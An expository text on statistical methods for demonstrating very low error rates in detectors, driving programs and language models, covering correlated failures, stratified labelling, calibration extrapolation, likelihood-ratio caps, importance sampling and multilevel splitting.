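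Some of the shared faults came from the same misunderstanding. Several students checked whether three points lie on a straight line by looking at the angle between them, and more than one forgot that the angle can be 0 as well as 180 degrees. Supporters of redundant programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had tested only one application and had not claimed that redundancy is useless. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in the development environment would not reduce shared failures much.

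Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) explain in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems* why such correlation is normal. Some inputs are harder than others, so a failure by one program suggests that the input is hard and that the other program is more likely to fail too. This happens even if the two teams never communicate. For detectors that rely on a camera, the worker in dark overalls is a hard input.

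AI coding agents also make shared mistakes. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs that agents from several companies had written in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected. Many agents had used the wrong circle in the same geometric calculation.

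Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 to 131, when Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from every possible group of three programs. The improvement came mainly from the worst programs. The highest count fell from 10,469 for a single program to 419 for a group of three. At the 95th percentile, the count fell only from 429 to 419, because several programs shared the fault that caused those failures.

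### Shared errors between learned models

Learned models also tend to be wrong on the same inputs. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, compared seven object detectors on images from a driving simulator and measured how often both members of each pair were wrong about the same object. Two detectors from the YOLO family, YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n, shared errors on an average of 14.5 percent of objects. If their errors had been independent, with the same individual error rates, they would have shared errors on at most 3.6 percent. The best pair, FCOS and SSD, which have different architectures, shared errors on 7.1 percent of objects, compared with at most 3.9 percent if independent. Different designs helped, but the joint error rate was still nearly twice what multiplying the individual rates would give.

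Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 language models that judged whether statements were true. Both models in a pair accepted 13.3 percent of the false statements on average, and the correlation between their errors was 0.25. Reading each model's verdict from its internal activity instead of its answer made the verdicts more accurate but no more independent.

With one method of reading the internal activity, choosing models from different developers' families reduced the correlation only from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false statements that both models accepted fell from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another method, that share rose slightly. Gorbett and colleagues conclude that accuracy matters more than diversity when choosing a second model. This is partly because their models err so often that even independent errors would frequently coincide. If two detectors each erred 1 percent of the time,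 a correlation of 0.25 would account for 96 percent of their joint errors, so independence would matter far more. It is unknown whether correlations from models that err as often as theirs carry over to much better ones.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without labels. They gave the models pairs of statements of which exactly one is true, such as "*x* is larger than *y*" and "*x* is smaller than *y*". If both models accept both statements, both are wrong about the false one. But if both accept the false statement and reject the true one, the method misses the error, because without labels their answers look the same as correct ones. The method therefore gives a minimum for the shared error rate, not the maximum that a safety claim needs.

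### Testing the pair directly

The two detectors therefore have to be tested together. To show that they are both wrong on no more than 0.0001 of images, the testers need 29,956 images, with at least one detector right on each. A single detector with that target needs the same number. Showing separately that each detector errs on at most 1 percent of images doesn't reduce the number, because multiplying the two rates assumes that the detectors err independently. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify an assumption of independence at the reliability flight software needs.

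The testers can skip labelling the images on which the detectors disagree, because with only two categories one detector must be right. But if each detector errs on 1 percent of images, they disagree on at most 2 percent, so at least about 29,360 images still need labels.

Records of each detector's individual errors add only modest evidence about how often the detectors fail together. Littlewood and colleagues considered two programs whose failure rates, 0.001 and 0.0005, are already known, so only their joint failure rate is uncertain. Before the test, all joint failure rates from 0 to 0.0005 are equally plausible, so there is a 95 percent probability that the rate is below 0.000475. After 10,000 demands with no joint failure, that bound falls to 0.000286. If the assessor also knows that the first program failed ten times and the second five times during the test, it falls to 0.00018.

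If neither program fails in the 10,000 demands, the bound rises to 0.000485, slightly above its starting value. Given their known failure rates, the programs should have failed about 15 times between them. Overlapping failures affect fewer demands than separate ones, so a test with no failures makes overlap more plausible.

The testers could also measure the overlap by looking only at the first detector's errors. If the first detector errs on 1 percent of images, and the second errs on at most 1 percent of those same images, the joint error rate is at most 0.0001. To show that the second detector meets this limit, the testers need 299 of the first detector's errors, and the second must get all of them right. At one error per 100 images, they would have to label about 29,900 random images to find that many errors, almost exactly the number for the direct test. This method needs fewer labels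 only if the testers can find the errors without labelling images at random.

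## Getting more from fewer real labels

If an easily obtained signal indicates where the errors are, testers can label more images there than random sampling would, then correct for the imbalance. They can also label images classified with moderate confidence, where errors are common, and extrapolate the error rate to 99.99 percent confidence. Both approaches improve an estimate of the error rate much more than they improve a guaranteed upper bound on it.

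### Labelling suspicious images more often

In stratified sampling, testers divide the images into groups, label a random sample from each group and combine the results. If group *h* makes up a share *W*ₕ of all images and has error rate *p*ₕ, the overall error rate is

Σ *W*ₕ*p*ₕ, summed over all groups.

Suppose testers run a second model on every image in the robot detector's top band, and it flags 5 percent of them as suspicious. The band's overall error rate is 0.1 percent, and the flagged images contain 90 percent of the errors. The error rate is 1.8 percent among flagged images and about 0.0105 percent among the rest. The testers know the 5 and 95 percent shares exactly, because they can count the flagged images without labelling any.

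The estimate is most precise when the number of labels in each group is proportional to *W*ₕ√(*p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)). This is 0.0066 for the images that the second model flagged and 0.0097 for the others, so about 41 percent of the labels go to the flagged 5 percent of images. With *n* labels, the variance of the estimate is (0.0066 + 0.0097)²/*n*, or about 0.00027/*n*. The variance for a simple random sample is 0.001/*n*, so it needs about 3.7 times as many labels for the same precision. Measuring the error rate to within 10 percent of its true value at 95 percent statistical confidence takes about 103,000 labels with stratification and 384,000 without it.

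The testers don't know the two error rates in advance, but a rough guess is enough. Splitting the labels evenly between the groups would still cut the number of labels needed by a factor of 3.6. Labelling each group in proportion to its size would reduce the number by only 1.5 percent, because nearly all of the gain comes from giving the flagged images a larger share of the labels than their share of the images.

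### Why a guarantee gains less

An upper bound has to allow for errors in places where the testers have hardly looked. If they find no errors in any group, the bound on the overall error rate is about

3 × the largest value of *W*ₕ/*n*ₕ,

where *n*ₕ is the number of labels in group *h*. The reason is that a bad detector has the best chance of passing if all its errors are in the group with the fewest labels for its size.

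For a bound of 0.001, the testers therefore need about 150 flagged and 2,850 unflagged images without an error. The total of 3,000 is about as many as the 2,995 in an ordinary zero-failure test. The second model doesn't reduce the number of labels needed, because the unflagged images need their own zero-failure test.

The difference between an estimate and a bound also appears when the testers find errors. A random sample of 4,000 images and a stratified sample of 1,075 both estimate an error rate of 0.001 with a typical error of 0.0005. The random sample would contain about 4 errors, which gives an upper bound of 0.0023. The stratified sample would contain about 640 unflagged images, probably without an error, so the error rate among unflagged images could be as high as 0.0047. Even if the testers knew the flagged images' error rate exactly, the overall bound would be about 0.0054. The stratified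 estimate is precise only if errors among unflagged images are as rare as the example assumes, and 640 images are too few to confirm that.

If the testers could assume that the second model flags at least 90 percent of the errors, 165 flagged images without an error would be enough to support the 99.9 percent claim. But to show that the model flags this many, they would need 29 randomly found errors, all of them flagged. At an error rate of 0.001, they would have to label about 29,000 random images to find them. The errors that both models make, such as the one involving the worker in dark overalls, are all among the unflagged images.

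### Letting each label guide the next

Testers can also label images one at a time, using each result to choose the next image. In *Operational Calibration*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) used this approach to correct a classifier's confidence in a new setting. Their example is a hospital that buys a model for reading medical images. The hospital's images differ from the training data, and confirming a single label may require a biopsy.

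The method starts from the classifier's own confidence and adjusts it image by image, without changing the classifier's answers. It uses the classifier's internal representation, in which similar images lie close together. If a confident answer turns out to be wrong, the method also lowers the confidence of answers to nearby images. A statistical model called a Gaussian process estimates how uncertain each corrected confidence still is, and the method uses this uncertainty to choose the next image to label. Two images that started with the same confidence can end up with different ones, which the usual correction methods do not allow.

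On some difficult tasks, this method removed about 71 to 97 percent of the errors made with more than 90 percent confidence. It used about a tenth of the labelled data that standard learning methods needed to work at all. Li and colleagues put the typical requirement at tens to a few hundred labels.

If the same percentages applied to a robot detector with 200 errors in its top band of 20,000 images, between 6 and 58 errors would remain. The band would hold slightly fewer images after the correction, so the error rate would be between about 0.0003 and 0.003, which could be below or above the 0.001 target. The labels used for the correction can't show whether the detector meets the target, because the method chose those images itself and has already adjusted its output to fit them. The testers still need to check 2,995 new random images and find no errors, but the corrected detector is more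 likely to pass that test.

### Reweighting old tests to match real use

Many developers already have a labelled test set, but its mixture of conditions differs from the operational profile. Wiesbrock gives the example of a program that recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs measures an accuracy of 94 percent, while a tester with the opposite mixture measures 86 percent. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the accuracy there is 90.7 percent. Either tester could have obtained this figure by weighting the cat and dog results by the real proportions.

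For a railway or a factory, someone first has to work out those proportions. Wiesbrock proposes a structured list of everything that can occur in the system's surroundings, such as types of track, signals and weather, with a probability for each combination. Engineers specify how often each feature occurs and how the features depend on one another, and an algorithm calculates the probabilities of the combinations. Testers then assign each existing test case to its combination and weight the result by the combination's probability divided by its share of the test set.

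For this to work well, the test set must contain examples of every combination that occurs with non-negligible probability. At a target of 0.0001, a combination that makes up one image in 10,000 is not negligible. The combinations should also be specific enough that the failure rate is constant within each one. Wiesbrock admits that this is hardly possible in practice, but argues that an approximate model is better than none.

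Wiesbrock also warns that reweighting changes the statistical significance of the results. The change can be large. Suppose the robot's test set contains 30,000 top-band images without an error, but only 300 of them show the hall in dim light, which accounts for 20 percent of real use. Without weighting, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.0001. Weighting can correct the average, but the bound then depends on the 300 dim images and rises to 3 × 0.2/300, or 0.002, which is too high to support even a claim of 99.9 percent.

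The estimate can also be wrong if the assumed proportions are wrong. If the detector errs on 0.4 percent of images in dim light and none in bright light, its overall error rate is 0.08 percent when 20 percent of the images are dim and 0.12 percent when 30 percent are.

### Keeping a separate account for each situation

A pooled error rate also doesn't show how unevenly the evidence is spread across operating conditions. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides these conditions into situations, such as "foggy, dawn or dusk", and counts successes and failures separately for each. It then weights the results by how often each situation occurs. When it is unclear which situation an image belongs to, the method splits the result by probability. If a situation has a probability of 80 percent, a failure adds 0.8 to that situation's failure count, and the remaining 0.2 goes to the alternatives.

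For each situation, the method reports an expected success rate and a measure of uncertainty. After *n* observations with *s* successes, in its standard setting, these are

expected success rate = (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

uncertainty = 2/(*n* + 2)

Herd and colleagues tested an object detector on 10,000 images from BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes. For people, the results included:

| Situation | People found | People missed | Expected success rate | Uncertainty |
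|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3 percent | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0 percent | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1 percent | 0.0053 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0 percent | 0.0833 |

Combining the separate situations into one overall figure gave the same expected success rate for people as the pooled data, 65.3 percent, but the uncertainty was 21 times as large. For bicycles, cars and trucks, it was 15 to 25 times as large. By the formula above, the combined uncertainty for people corresponds to about 1,150 observations instead of 24,650. Even if the detector had found everyone, 1,150 observations would be too few to support a claim of 99.9 percent.

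The detector missed a third of the people, so the experiment is far from a test of a 99.9 percent claim. At that level, the starting assumptions would matter much more than they did here. Changing the success rate assumed before seeing data from 10 to 90 percent moved the result for clear days by only 0.0004. That is trivial next to a success rate of 65 percent, but it is nearly half the error rate that a 99.9 percent claim allows and about four times what a 99.99 percent claim allows. The formula also assigns an expected success rate of 50 percent to any situation without data. If such a situation made up one image in 1,000, it would add 0.0005 to the expected error rate, so a 99.99 percent claim could not be justified until somebody collected images of it.

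This strictness helps testers decide what to label next by directing them to situations with few observations. But the number of situations multiplies with every condition added, and ten conditions with three values each give 59,049. Herd and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also acknowledge that failures may cluster within a situation, for example among people in dark clothing at night. The method also can't account for situations that nobody has thought to define.

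### Reading a calibration curve beyond its data

Errors are common enough at moderate confidence that a few hundred labels can show how the error rate changes with confidence. Developers can fit a calibration curve, which relates reported confidence to the true error rate, to those labels and read off its value at 99.99 percent, but that value depends mostly on the type of curve they chose.

A common choice is a straight line in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of being right and the probability of being wrong. With two categories, the reported log-odds are the difference between the two raw scores. Suppose the labels suggest that the true log-odds are 0.9 times the reported ones. The first curve below extends this line to the highest confidence levels. The second adds an error floor of 0.1 percent, because in one image in 1,000 a person is indistinguishable from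 the background, whatever the score.

| Reported confidence | Error rate on the straight line | Error rate with a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 12.2 percent | 12.2 percent |
| 99 percent | 1.57 percent | 1.67 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 0.20 percent | 0.30 percent |
| 99.99 percent | 0.025 percent | 0.125 percent |

The two curves predict nearly the same error rate at 90 percent confidence, but their predictions differ by a factor of five at 99.99 percent. Telling them apart would take about 66,000 labels on images scored at 99 percent. With images scored at 99.99 percent, 3,000 labels would distinguish them nearly as well, because the straight line predicts fewer than one error among those images and the other curve predicts three or four.

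Even if the straight line is the right form, a small error in its slope has a larger relative effect on the error rate at higher confidence. If the slope is 0.85 instead of 0.9, the error rate at 90 percent confidence rises by about a tenth, from 12.2 to 13.4 percent, but at 99.99 percent confidence it rises by more than half, from 0.025 to 0.040 percent.

### Capping the strength of evidence

Forensic scientists face the same problem when they compare voices, faces or fragments of glass. They express the strength of evidence as a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1,000 means that the evidence is 1,000 times as probable if two recordings come from the same speaker as if they come from different speakers. A program scores how similar the recordings are, and a fitted curve converts the score into a likelihood ratio. The most extreme ratios come from the most extreme scores, where there is the least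 data.

In *Avoiding overstating the strength of forensic evidence*, Morrison and Poh fitted 1,000 curves, each to ten same-origin and ten different-origin simulated scores whose true likelihood ratios they knew. The further the true ratio was from the neutral value of 1, the more the curves disagreed, and many greatly overstated the strength of the evidence.

One remedy they describe, from earlier work, is to cap the ratio according to the validation data. The rule imagines one additional comparison in which the system gives a misleading result at the proposed cap. If that single case would make the system worse for decisions than one that always reports a ratio of 1, the cap is too high. For a likelihood ratio *LR* above 1, the condition is

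(*s* + 1)/(*S* + 1) + *LR* × (*d* + 1)/(*D* + 1) < 1

*D* is the number of comparisons between different sources, and *d* is how many of them gave a ratio above *LR*. *S* is the number of comparisons within the same source, and *s* is how many of them gave a ratio of *LR* or less. Even if no different-source comparison gave a misleading result, the cap must be below *D* + 1. A laboratory with 1,000 such comparisons therefore cannot report a ratio above 1,001, even if its fitted curve gives a higher one.

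For the robot's detector, the comparison images are those showing people, because a high score for "clear" would be wrong there. If people and empty floor are equally common, 99.99 percent confidence in "clear" requires a likelihood ratio of 9,999, and therefore at least 9,999 images of people. If 19 in 20 images show an empty floor, the odds of "clear" are 19 to 1 before the detector processes an image, so a ratio of about 526 is enough.

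The cap is less strict than a zero-failure test at 95 percent statistical confidence. A cap of about 1,000 can be based on 1,000 comparisons without a misleading result, but these give only 63.2 percent statistical confidence, the same as the robot detector's 1,000-image test.

Reusing the same people in several comparisons inflates the count, as it does in tests of face and fingerprint recognition. Ten speakers with two recordings each can provide 90 comparisons between different speakers, so the cap on the likelihood ratio could be as high as 91. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *lir* package includes a simpler cap, which keeps the ratio between 1/*N* and *N* for *N* sources. With ten speakers, the highest possible ratio is 10.

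A cap can reduce a detector's apparent certainty by many orders of magnitude. *A score based likelihood ratio framework for deepfake image identification* (Guo, Li and Tang, 2026) applied the first rule to a program that distinguishes real faces from manipulated ones. The fitted curves gave some images likelihood ratios of up to about 10 billion. Most real images scored near 0.4 and most fakes near 0.6, and the smoothing method had produced tiny probabilities for the range between them from almost no data. The rule capped the ratio at about 98, which corresponds to 99 percent confidence if real and fake images are equally common.

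The researchers set the cap using calibration data that contained 6,367 real frames from 199 videos. The number of frames alone would have allowed a cap of nearly 6,368, but the actual cap was much lower because the condition also counts real frames that already look fake. More data of the same kind would not necessarily raise it much. A cap also does not protect against changes in the data. On five other collections of faces, the program ranked a random fake above a random real image only 62 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent on data from the original collection.

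Morrison and Poh consider the cap arguably too conservative, and they dislike its abruptness, since all scores beyond the limit get the same ratio. They also tested gentler methods that pull every ratio towards 1, more strongly when data are scarce. One adds a small amount of artificial, uninformative data before fitting the curve. This avoids the sudden cut-off, but Morrison and Poh call the choice of how much artificial data to add ultimately arbitrary.

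### Forecasting rare outputs from near misses

Another way to extrapolate is extreme value theory, which uses only the most extreme observations instead of the whole curve. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) applied it in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to language models that might reveal how to make dangerous chemical or biological substances. A developer may get no harmful answers in a thousand test requests, then receive millions of requests once the model is in use.

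Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer another. Jones and colleagues therefore measured the probability of a harmful answer to each request instead of recording a single yes or no. This reveals near misses, such as a request with a one-in-10,000 chance of a harmful answer. That request looks harmless in an ordinary test, but it is much more worrying than one with a one-in-a-billion chance.

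The forecast assumes that the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks in size by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or to two-thirds of its size. The riskiest of 10,000 should then have an exponent of about 2.7, which is a probability of 0.002, and the riskiest of 100,000 an exponent of about 1.8, or 0.017. The researchers estimated this trend by fitting a line to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

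The researchers compared these forecasts with ones from a log-normal curve fitted to all the requests. The test sets had 100 to 1,000 requests, and most forecasts were for 10,000 to 90,000. The researchers measured the average errors on a logarithmic scale, and the table shows them as factors.

| Quantity forecast | Typical error, line through the ten highest | Typical error, log-normal curve |
|---|---|---|
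| Highest probability of one specific harmful answer | factor of 50 | factor of 250 |
| Share of requests above a chosen probability | factor of 6 to 7 | factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one such answer, forecast from 1,000 requests | factor of 20 | factor of 320 |

The second row is the closest to an error rate, and there the choice of curve changed the typical error by a factor of several hundred or more. The forecasts behind the average in the first row varied widely, with 72 percent of the line's forecasts falling within a factor of ten of the true value. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake for a safety claim, and the line underestimated 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the log-normal curve.

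The robot's detector gives the same answer every time it sees the same image, but it has near misses too. Testers could take labelled images of people, record the probability the detector assigns to "clear" for each one, and use the ten highest to forecast how often that probability reaches 99.9 percent. If the forecast were 0.0002 and the typical error were again a factor of six, the true rate could easily be 0.0012, above the target. Jones and colleagues give no margin of error for individual forecasts, and they assume that requests in use come from the same distribution as those in the test. Near misses also reveal only errors that develop gradually. If the detector scores most people correctly by a wide margin but mistakes one worker in dark overalls for part of a machine with complete confidence, the other images will not reveal that error.

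## Simulation and importance sampling

The testers could also run the robot's detector on computer-generated images of the hall. These cost very little, and their labels are correct because the simulator's settings determine whether a person is in view. Testers can generate each scene independently of the others. The remaining condition of the three for a valid test is that the images must match what the camera will record in use, both in content and in how often each kind of scene appears.

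### How far plain simulation goes

Plain simulation generates scenes at the frequencies in the operational profile and counts the errors. Suppose the simulator renders ten images a second and a fifth of them fall in the detector's top band. The simulator then takes about four hours to produce the 29,956 top-band images needed for a zero-failure test of the 99.99 percent claim.

Estimating the error rate takes longer. After *n* draws, the typical error of the estimate, as a fraction of the true rate *p*, is

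√((1 − *p*)/(*np*))

For an error rate of 0.0001, reducing the relative standard error to 10 percent takes about a million top-band images, or nearly six days of rendering. The margin at 95 percent statistical confidence is then about 20 percent of the error rate.

Plain simulation is much slower for driverless cars, because each test is a whole drive and crashes are rarer. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, simulated drives of 400 metres on a two-lane highway. The car crashed in about one drive in 6 million. Estimating that rate to within 30 percent takes 190 million drives, or 76 million kilometres. That many drives produce about 30 crashes, which agrees with the rule of 30.

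### Drawing errors more often than they occur

Importance sampling makes the simulator generate dangerous scenes more often than they really occur, then gives each error a smaller weight to compensate. It works like labelling suspicious images more often, except that the testers create the images.

Let *P*(*x*) be the probability of scene *x* in real use and *q*(*x*) the probability that the simulator draws it. Let *e*(*x*) be 1 if the detector gets the scene wrong and 0 otherwise. The error rate is

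*p* = Σ *P*(*x*) *e*(*x*) = Σ *q*(*x*) × [*P*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] × *e*(*x*), summed over all scenes.

The second form is an average over scenes drawn according to *q*. The testers can therefore draw *n* scenes from *q* and estimate the error rate as

(1/*n*) Σ *w*(*xᵢ*) *e*(*xᵢ*), where *w*(*x*) = *P*(*x*)/*q*(*x*).

Suppose crouching workers in dim light appear in one real scene in 1,000, and the testers make them half of all simulated scenes. Each such scene then has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. If the testers draw 1,000 scenes in total and the detector makes 25 errors on the ones with crouching workers, those errors add 25 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.00005 to the estimated error rate.

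The estimate is correct on average if *q* gives some probability to every possible scene that the detector would get wrong. The ideal *q* would draw only errors, in proportion to how often they really occur. Every weight would then equal *p*, so a single draw would give the exact answer. But *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) points out that nobody can construct this distribution without already knowing *p*.

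### A worked example

Suppose glare is measured on a scale where it follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and the detector errs exactly when glare exceeds 3.72. The probability of an error is then 0.0000996, or about one in 10,000. Plain sampling needs about a million draws to estimate this probability with a relative standard error of 10 percent.

The testers could instead draw the glare from a normal distribution centred at 3.72, so that about half of the draws are errors. Dividing one bell curve by the other gives the weight of a draw *x*:

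*w*(*x*) = exp(−3.72*x* + 3.72²/2)

An error at 3.72 has a weight of about 0.001, and one at 4.5 has a weight of about 0.00005, because such extreme glare is much rarer in reality. The average weight of an error is about 0.0002. Since half of the draws are errors, the estimate is about 0.0001, which matches the true error rate.

The number of draws depends on how much the weighted results vary. The average of *w*² over all draws, counting non-errors as zero, is 5.15 × 10⁻⁸. Dividing by *p*² and subtracting 1 gives a relative variance of 4.19. Reaching a relative standard error of 10 percent therefore takes 4.19/0.1², or about 420 draws, while plain sampling would take 2,400 times as many.

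Importance sampling is much less efficient for realistic scenes because they depend on many quantities. The weight of a scene is the product of one ratio for each quantity the testers alter, so small variations in many ratios multiply into large variations in the weight. If the testers shift each of 100 independent normal quantities by only 0.3 standard deviations, the variance of the weights is about 8,100 times the square of their average, and a few draws with very large weights determine the result.

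### Learning where a driving program fails

The testers in the example know where the errors are, but O'Kelly and colleagues had to find them first. They simulated six cars on a two-kilometre stretch of a Californian highway and estimated how often the car under test came within a fraction of a second of a collision. They used the cross-entropy method to find a good sampling distribution. In each round of this method, the tester simulates a batch of scenarios, selects the most dangerous ones, for example the worst 1 percent, and shifts the sampling distribution towards them.

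The learned distribution made the other cars box in the car under test and made the cars behind it 20 percent faster. Sampling from this distribution produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain simulation. For an event with a probability of about 0.00008, 100,000 of these runs were as precise as about 400,000 plain ones.

However, learning the distribution took 100 rounds of 5,000 runs. With the same total of 600,000 runs, plain simulation would have given a more precise estimate of that one probability. The method does better if testers can reuse the learned distribution, or if the events are rarer.

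Feng and colleagues achieved much larger gains by changing how the surrounding cars in their simulation behave only at critical moments. At those moments, a neural network sets the probability that one of the cars makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in. The cars drive normally almost all the time, so most of the ratios in the weight are exactly 1.

The car under test crashed in 0.32 percent of these drives, 20,000 times as often as in normal traffic. Estimating the real crash rate to within 30 percent took an average of 91,000 drives instead of 190 million, a speed-up of 2,100. The speed-up is smaller than the increase in crashes because the weights are unequal, so the estimate needs about 290 crashes instead of 30. For drives of 25 kilometres, the speed-up was about 940. These figures don't include training the network, but the same network worked for a second driving program without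 retraining.

To check the accelerated test, Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million plain drives, and the two crash rates agreed. The plain drives produced only about 37 crashes, so if the accelerated test had missed a kind of crash that makes up a tenth of the total, the comparison would probably not have revealed it.

They then put a real car on two test tracks and surrounded it with virtual traffic. The estimates took 156 and 117 drives to reach the same precision that would take more than 20 million drives in normal traffic. If 156 ordinary drives passed without a crash, the upper bound on the crash rate would be 1.9 percent per drive. The much stronger conclusion from the track tests depends on the model of normal traffic being accurate and on the network producing every important kind of crash.

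*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) extended these methods to a commercial self-driving truck system. The paper's two learned search methods found failures where plain simulation found none. These failures help developers repair the system, but they give no error rate unless each one is correctly weighted.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting reaches a rare error through a series of less rare events. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) traces the method to work by Kahn and Harris in 1951. It requires a score for how close each input comes to an error. For simulated images of people, the score could be the probability that the robot's detector assigns to "clear".

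Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted a version that chooses the intermediate levels as it runs:

1. Draw 10,000 inputs at random and score them.
2. Keep the tenth with the highest scores. The lowest score among them becomes the first level.
3. Copy these inputs until there are 10,000 again, then change each copy through 1,000 small random steps. Reject any step that takes an input below the level.
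4. Keep the best tenth of the new inputs, which sets a higher level, and repeat until the level reaches an actual error.
5. Multiply the shares kept at each stage.

If each of four stages keeps a tenth, the error probability is 0.1⁴, or 0.0001. In general, it is

*p* = *P*₁ × *P*₂ × … × *P*ₖ,

where each factor is the chance of reaching one level from the level before.

Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Earlier researchers had specified 500 properties for the network and proved that 172 could fail. Splitting found a failure for all 172. Plain sampling with 10 billion inputs missed 8 of the rarest and took about 3 minutes per run, compared with 3 seconds for splitting. Where both methods gave an estimate and failures were common enough to count accurately, the results agreed closely.

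At an error rate of 0.0001, however, splitting with these settings is slower than plain sampling. Each stage evaluates the network about 10 million times, so four stages take 40 million evaluations. Plain sampling needs only a million for a relative standard error of 10 percent. Splitting is faster for much rarer errors. At a probability of 10⁻⁸, it takes about 80 million evaluations, while plain sampling takes 10 billion.

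Webb and colleagues measured the share of small random changes to a single image that alter the label an image classifier gives it. A classifier's error rate in use also depends on which images it receives. Estimating that rate would require random changes to the scene itself, such as moving a worker or dimming a lamp.

Splitting also depends on the score. Like forecasts from near misses, it works best for errors that develop gradually. The scenes around a sudden error have low scores, so the method may discard them at the first stage. *SCARCE* (2026) replaces the hand-made score with one learned from data, for errors such as misclassified images and unsafe answers from language models. The learned score still has to rank inputs correctly near errors that the data may not contain.

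### When the sampling distribution misses a region

Importance sampling can give a low estimate and still appear precise. In the glare example, suppose the detector also errs when glare falls below −3, perhaps because the image is too flat to show an outline. The total error probability is now about 0.00145. If the testers don't know about the second region, they still centre their draws on 3.72. The chance that any of their 420 draws falls below −3 is about one in 260 million.

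Their estimate is therefore still about 0.0001, less than a fourteenth of the true value, with an apparent relative standard error of 10 percent. They calculate that standard error from their draws, none of which came from the missed region. If one had, its weight would be about 70 million or more, and the estimated "probability" would exceed 100,000.

Repeating the test would almost certainly give the same wrong answer. Testers who know about both regions can fix this by centring half of the draws at 3.72 and half at −3. About 670 draws then estimate the total with a relative standard error of 10 percent. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) describes an algorithm that adapts such a mixture automatically. In numerical examples, the algorithm accurately estimated failure probabilities from 0.01 to 0.00001.

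Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, proved that missing a region can cause this kind of hidden underestimate, and showed it in an experiment with two failure regions. The cross-entropy method with a single bell curve found only one region and underestimated the probability by about 50 percent, while usually reporting a relative error below 5 percent. Estimates from a version of multilevel splitting were 30 to 40 percent too low. The events in the experiment were far rarer than one in 10,000, with probabilities as low as about 10⁻²⁴.

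O'Kelly and colleagues' results may show a milder form of the same problem. The table compares their estimates for a driving program that uses laser measurements. All figures are dangerous events per million runs, with standard errors.

| Time to collision falls below | Plain simulation, 1.3 million runs | Learned distribution, 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 seconds | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 19.8 ± 8.9 |
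| 0.15 seconds | 80.6 ± 7.9 | 66.1 ± 15 |
| 0.19 seconds | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,080 ± 95 |
| 0.20 seconds | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,640 ± 140 |

At the 0.19-second threshold, the learned distribution gave an estimate 19 percent lower than plain simulation, a difference of about 2.5 standard errors. For a second program, which also used camera images, all four of the learned distribution's estimates were lower than those from plain simulation, one by a factor of 2.3. Chance could explain part of this, especially since the estimates at different thresholds come from the same runs. But the estimates would also be low if the learned distribution rarely produced some kinds of dangerous situation.

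Feng and colleagues found that when their network trained on traffic it was itself controlling, crashes became more frequent during training, but the final test underestimated the crash rate. They avoided this by collecting the training data with a fixed, more varied policy. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the same danger in language models. A sampling method may produce the rare output more often and still give too little probability to some of the ways it can occur, which leads to extreme weights or a collapsed estimate.

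### What a guaranteed bound requires

As with stratified labelling, a guaranteed bound gains less than an estimate. If importance sampling finds no errors in *n* independent draws, the upper bound on the error rate is about

3 × *w*ₘₐₓ/*n*,

where *w*ₘₐₓ is the largest weight that an error could have. Both *P* and *q* add up to 1 over all scenes, so the weights cannot all be below 1. If errors could be anywhere, *w*ₘₐₓ is therefore at least 1, and a bound of 0.0001 takes about 30,000 draws. Plain simulation needs no more than that, since all its weights are exactly 1.

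Importance sampling can shorten the test only if the testers can rule out errors in some scenes. Suppose they can prove that the detector is always right on a set of scenes that accounts for 99 percent of occurrences. They can then draw only from the remaining 1 percent, giving each draw a weight of 0.01, and about 300 draws without an error give an upper bound of 0.0001 on the overall error rate.

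Arief and colleagues obtain such a proof by assuming what they call orthogonal monotonicity, which means that if a system fails under certain conditions, it also fails whenever every condition is at least as extreme. Suppose darkness and distance are the only things that matter to the robot's detector. If it finds a worker at a given darkness and distance, the assumption implies that it finds every worker who is closer and better lit. Each success therefore rules out errors in a rectangle of milder conditions.

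The method first runs simulations to find successes and failures. It then treats everything outside the rectangles as a possible failure and uses importance sampling to estimate the probability of this enlarged region. That probability is an upper bound on the true failure probability, and missing a failure region in the first stage makes the bound looser instead of wrong.

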